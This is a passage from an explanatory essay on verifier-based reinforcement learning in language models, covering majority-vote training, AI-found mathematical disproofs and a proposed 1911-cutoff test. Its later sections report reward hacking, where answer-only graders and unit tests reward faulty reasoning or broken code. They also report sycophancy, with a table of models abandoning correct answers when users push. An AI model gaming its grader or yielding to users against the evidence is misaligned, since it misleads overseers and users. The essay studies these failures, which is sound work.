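| $\beta$ | Correct answer | Commonest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% |
| 1 | 13% | 55% |
| 3 | 51% | 31% |
| 5 | 89% | 7% |

The correct answer overtakes its rival once $e^\beta$ exceeds 12, because the rival started out 12 times as common. After that, a vote among samples would also return the correct answer.

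Real training samples only a few replies to a question at a time. If 5% of the model's replies are correct, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct reply, 28% contain exactly one and 6% contain more. When all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so every value at step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If that 5% share holds, ten groups of eight have a 98% chance of including at least one correct reply. But updates from other questions change the same parameters and can make correct replies rarer before training rewards one.

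Zhou found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of olympiad problems, training raised the share solved at the first attempt from 10.2% to 25.1%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. But on questions that the base model got right between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 39 percentage points. That loss disappeared, and first-attempt accuracy rose to 29.0%, when training kept the model close to its original distribution on questions where none of eight trial replies was correct. So training can raise the probability of a correct answer that starts at 5%, but ordinary training doesn't reliably do so.

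### Does this only sharpen what was there?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that verifier training adds no new ability. They compared base models with trained ones on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

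With that many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard school maths questions that it had solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one reply reached the answer by valid steps. They concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions, and that training had made some solutions more likely but caused the model to lose others. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what it could solve.

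Even if this is entirely right, it doesn't weaken the case of the outnumbered answer. A person who asks once will usually see a wrong answer when the correct one makes up 5% of the model's replies, and the correct one when it makes up 89%. Finding a rare correct reply among 256 samples requires a verifier, which the person usually doesn't have.

"Sharpening" also refers to two different operations. One is lowering the temperature or raising the probability of every reply to some power, which makes the most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct. The other is training with a verifier's reward, which makes correct replies more likely wherever they rank. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the two on 120 competition problems. Verifier training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Raising the base model's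 probabilities to the fourth power produced no consistent gain on these problems, though it helped somewhat on an easier set.

In the same experiment, most of the gain came from a small number of token choices. The researchers let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the full gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced about a third of the gain. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) adds that training seldom promotes tokens to which the base model gave very low probability, although the rare exceptions may matter. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that the base model already has most of the parts of a good solution.

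Whether combining existing skills counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that verifier training creates abilities by making each step more reliable. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, independently. It then solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would most likely all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 35% of the time. It has learned no new steps, but it now often solves a problem that it almost never solved before.

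Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built an artificial task to watch this happen. A small model learned rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, one replacement at a time. It then had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the hardest problems by applying one rule after another. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Before training with this reward, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

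Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step. If "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" to "a", the trained model had learned to go straight from "bae" to "a". It found many such shortcuts and reused them. Training that merely imitated the model's own successful attempts produced far more invalid shortcuts, because it copied every step of a lucky success, including the bad ones. GRPO also learns from failures, which pushes down steps that are commoner in wrong attempts. Verifier training brought a similar improvement when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. (The token limit matters here. With more room, the base model might have solved some of the hard problems the long way.)

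If the base model never produces a correct reply, training needs outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed a model 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, then trained it with a verifier. They did this three times. On average across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary verifier training lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions gave the model new material, so the result is evidence about the combination, not about reinforcement learning alone.

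The 2025 finding therefore still describes short, ordinary training runs on fairly small models, but it looks much weaker as a limit on what verifier training can do. "Solved within 256 attempts" is also a strange criterion for having an ability, since a base model can in theory produce a correct reply that has a probability of one in a million, but users have no practical way to get it.

### When the check is the model's own vote

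Known answers are scarce, so some researchers replace them with the model's own most common answer and otherwise train as they would with a verifier. In the running example, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so replies with that answer get the reward and correct replies get nothing. At $\beta=3$, the wrong answer would rise to 97% of replies and the correct one would fall to 0.4%.

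Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked individual problems through this kind of training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Across three models and two sets of maths problems, the models already solved 44.5% of problems and kept solving them, learned to solve 0.7%, and got worse at 21.6%. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B eventually failed, the correct answer at first received about 58% of the votes, but almost none by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer led the vote, the correct one rarely regained the lead.

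The damage did not show in average scores. The same Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, and Qwen3-4B's average over four sets rose from 19.3% to 57.6%. These gains are real, and the jury theorem explains them. When the correct answer is already the model's most common answer, rewarding the vote winner makes the model give it more consistently. The same reward is harmful on questions where a wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

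### When most experts were wrong

Questions on which experts leaned towards the wrong answer are a much harder test, because neither the corpus nor its best sources favour the right one. There were several such questions in mathematics in 2026.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among $n$ points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a number that grows only slightly faster than $n$, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The conjecture stood until an internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. The Decoder's report *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) says that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

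The logic puzzle 3-SAT asks whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version. A model that matched the frequencies in that literature would have treated the hypothesis as true. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked Lean proof, and researchers produced simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose central algorithm came from an internal Claude model working without human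 input.

The third case is multiplication. The method taught in school takes about $n^2$ steps to multiply two $n$-digit numbers. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about $n\log n$ steps. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI beat that by a very small margin. In an October 2026 note on the new algorithm, Harvey writes that $n\log n$ was widely believed to be the best possible. Such an algorithm comes with an argument that counts its steps, so specialists can check the claim line by line, whatever they expected.

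In all three cases the contrary answer became acceptable because other people or programs could check it, however many experts had believed the opposite. Checking also lets a model succeed even if it is rarely right. If one attempt in 10,000 yields a valid proof, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of yielding at least one. A proof checker will identify it, whereas a vote among the same attempts would return the conventional view.

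The discoveries show that a system built on a text predictor can reach true answers that its sources mostly rejected. They are weaker evidence about what the models would have said if simply asked whether the conjectures were true. The models may well have repeated the textbooks. The results also don't separate the effect of verifier training from the effects of scale, search and human choice of problems, and a failure rate can't be calculated from a list of successes.

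### A model that stops at 1911

Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a test beyond mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The design allows a fair test because the examiners know the answer and the corpus can't contain it. But the corpus would contain some relevant evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein used that discrepancy to check his equations. A model could in principle do the same with figures from its training text, which would give it a partial verifier for a claim about the physical world.

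Either outcome would be hard to interpret. The model could succeed because a few pages from after 1915 slipped into its training text, or because the examiner's questions hinted at the answer. It might fail only because too little text survives from before 1911 to train a capable model. A single theory is also only one data point, so a fairer test would use many discoveries and cut-off dates. It would include popular ideas of the time that turned out to be wrong, so that a model couldn't do well simply by contradicting its sources.

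### What the grader accepts

Training with a verifier rewards whatever the verifier accepts. If it checks only the final number, a reply that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning gets full reward, and training makes that reasoning more common. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning pointed unambiguously to its answer and whether the reasoning affected that answer, and found that rewarding final answers ensured neither. Unit tests, which check a program on selected inputs, can likewise pass a program that fails on others. Even the proof checker Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement expresses what they meant.

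Shapira and colleagues point out that when a verifier rewards a false answer, someone has specified the check badly and can fix it, whereas a reward model trained on human ratings may reward one even while predicting the raters perfectly.

Many questions have no verifier. *SARL* (2026) calls this a bottleneck for reinforcement learning in subjects where the right answer is ambiguous. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Such a gap would be expected if much of the recent progress came from rewards available only for verifiable tasks, but open-ended work may also be harder to do, and it is certainly harder to score.

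The gap would matter less if skills learned on checkable problems carried over to the rest. Some carry over to new problems of a similar kind. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models on chains of three functions and tested them on chains of two to eight. On unseen combinations, reinforcement learning beat imitation alone by about 40 points on average, but it added little on familiar ones. The circuit shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned also worked with new variables. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that staged training took a model to a 100% pass rate on a family of puzzles designed to require a new strategy, but the skill transferred much less well to problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. All of these tasks had exact answers, and none of the experiments tests whether better reasoning helps in weighing conflicting sources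 about who designed the Harrow Bridge. It might, but reasoning can't recover drawings that the model has never seen.

### Retrieval and tools

For questions like that one, the useful correction usually comes from a document, a measurement or a program's output that the model receives while it is working, rather than from its training text. Reynolds gives the example of a model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the function. He expects training on human ratings to improve how well replies suit a conversation before it improves their connection to the facts.

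A correction also has to change the answer when it is right and leave it alone when it is wrong. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured this for ten models on a set of 600 multiple-choice questions, 555 of them usable for the older models. When a model's answer was right, a user suggested a wrong option. When it was wrong, the user suggested the right one. Five of the models show how much the responses differed:

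| Model | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 points |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 points |

The difference resembles the measure $D$ used earlier for tracking, with the suggestion in place of the fact. SmolLM3 accepted every correction, valid or invalid, so its final answer depended on the user and not on the question. GPT-4o-mini tended to reject both kinds. These models are small or old, and the three smallest, including SmolLM3 and Gemma3, had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning.

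The user in this test offered no evidence, so a model could tell good suggestions from bad only by using what it had learned in training. Search can retrieve evidence, such as the signed drawings of a bridge, but it can also retrieve other people's mistakes. In the earlier experiments with conflicting tables, repeating an unreliable source was enough to change models' answers, and a model trained to please may treat a confidently written web page much as it treats a confident user.
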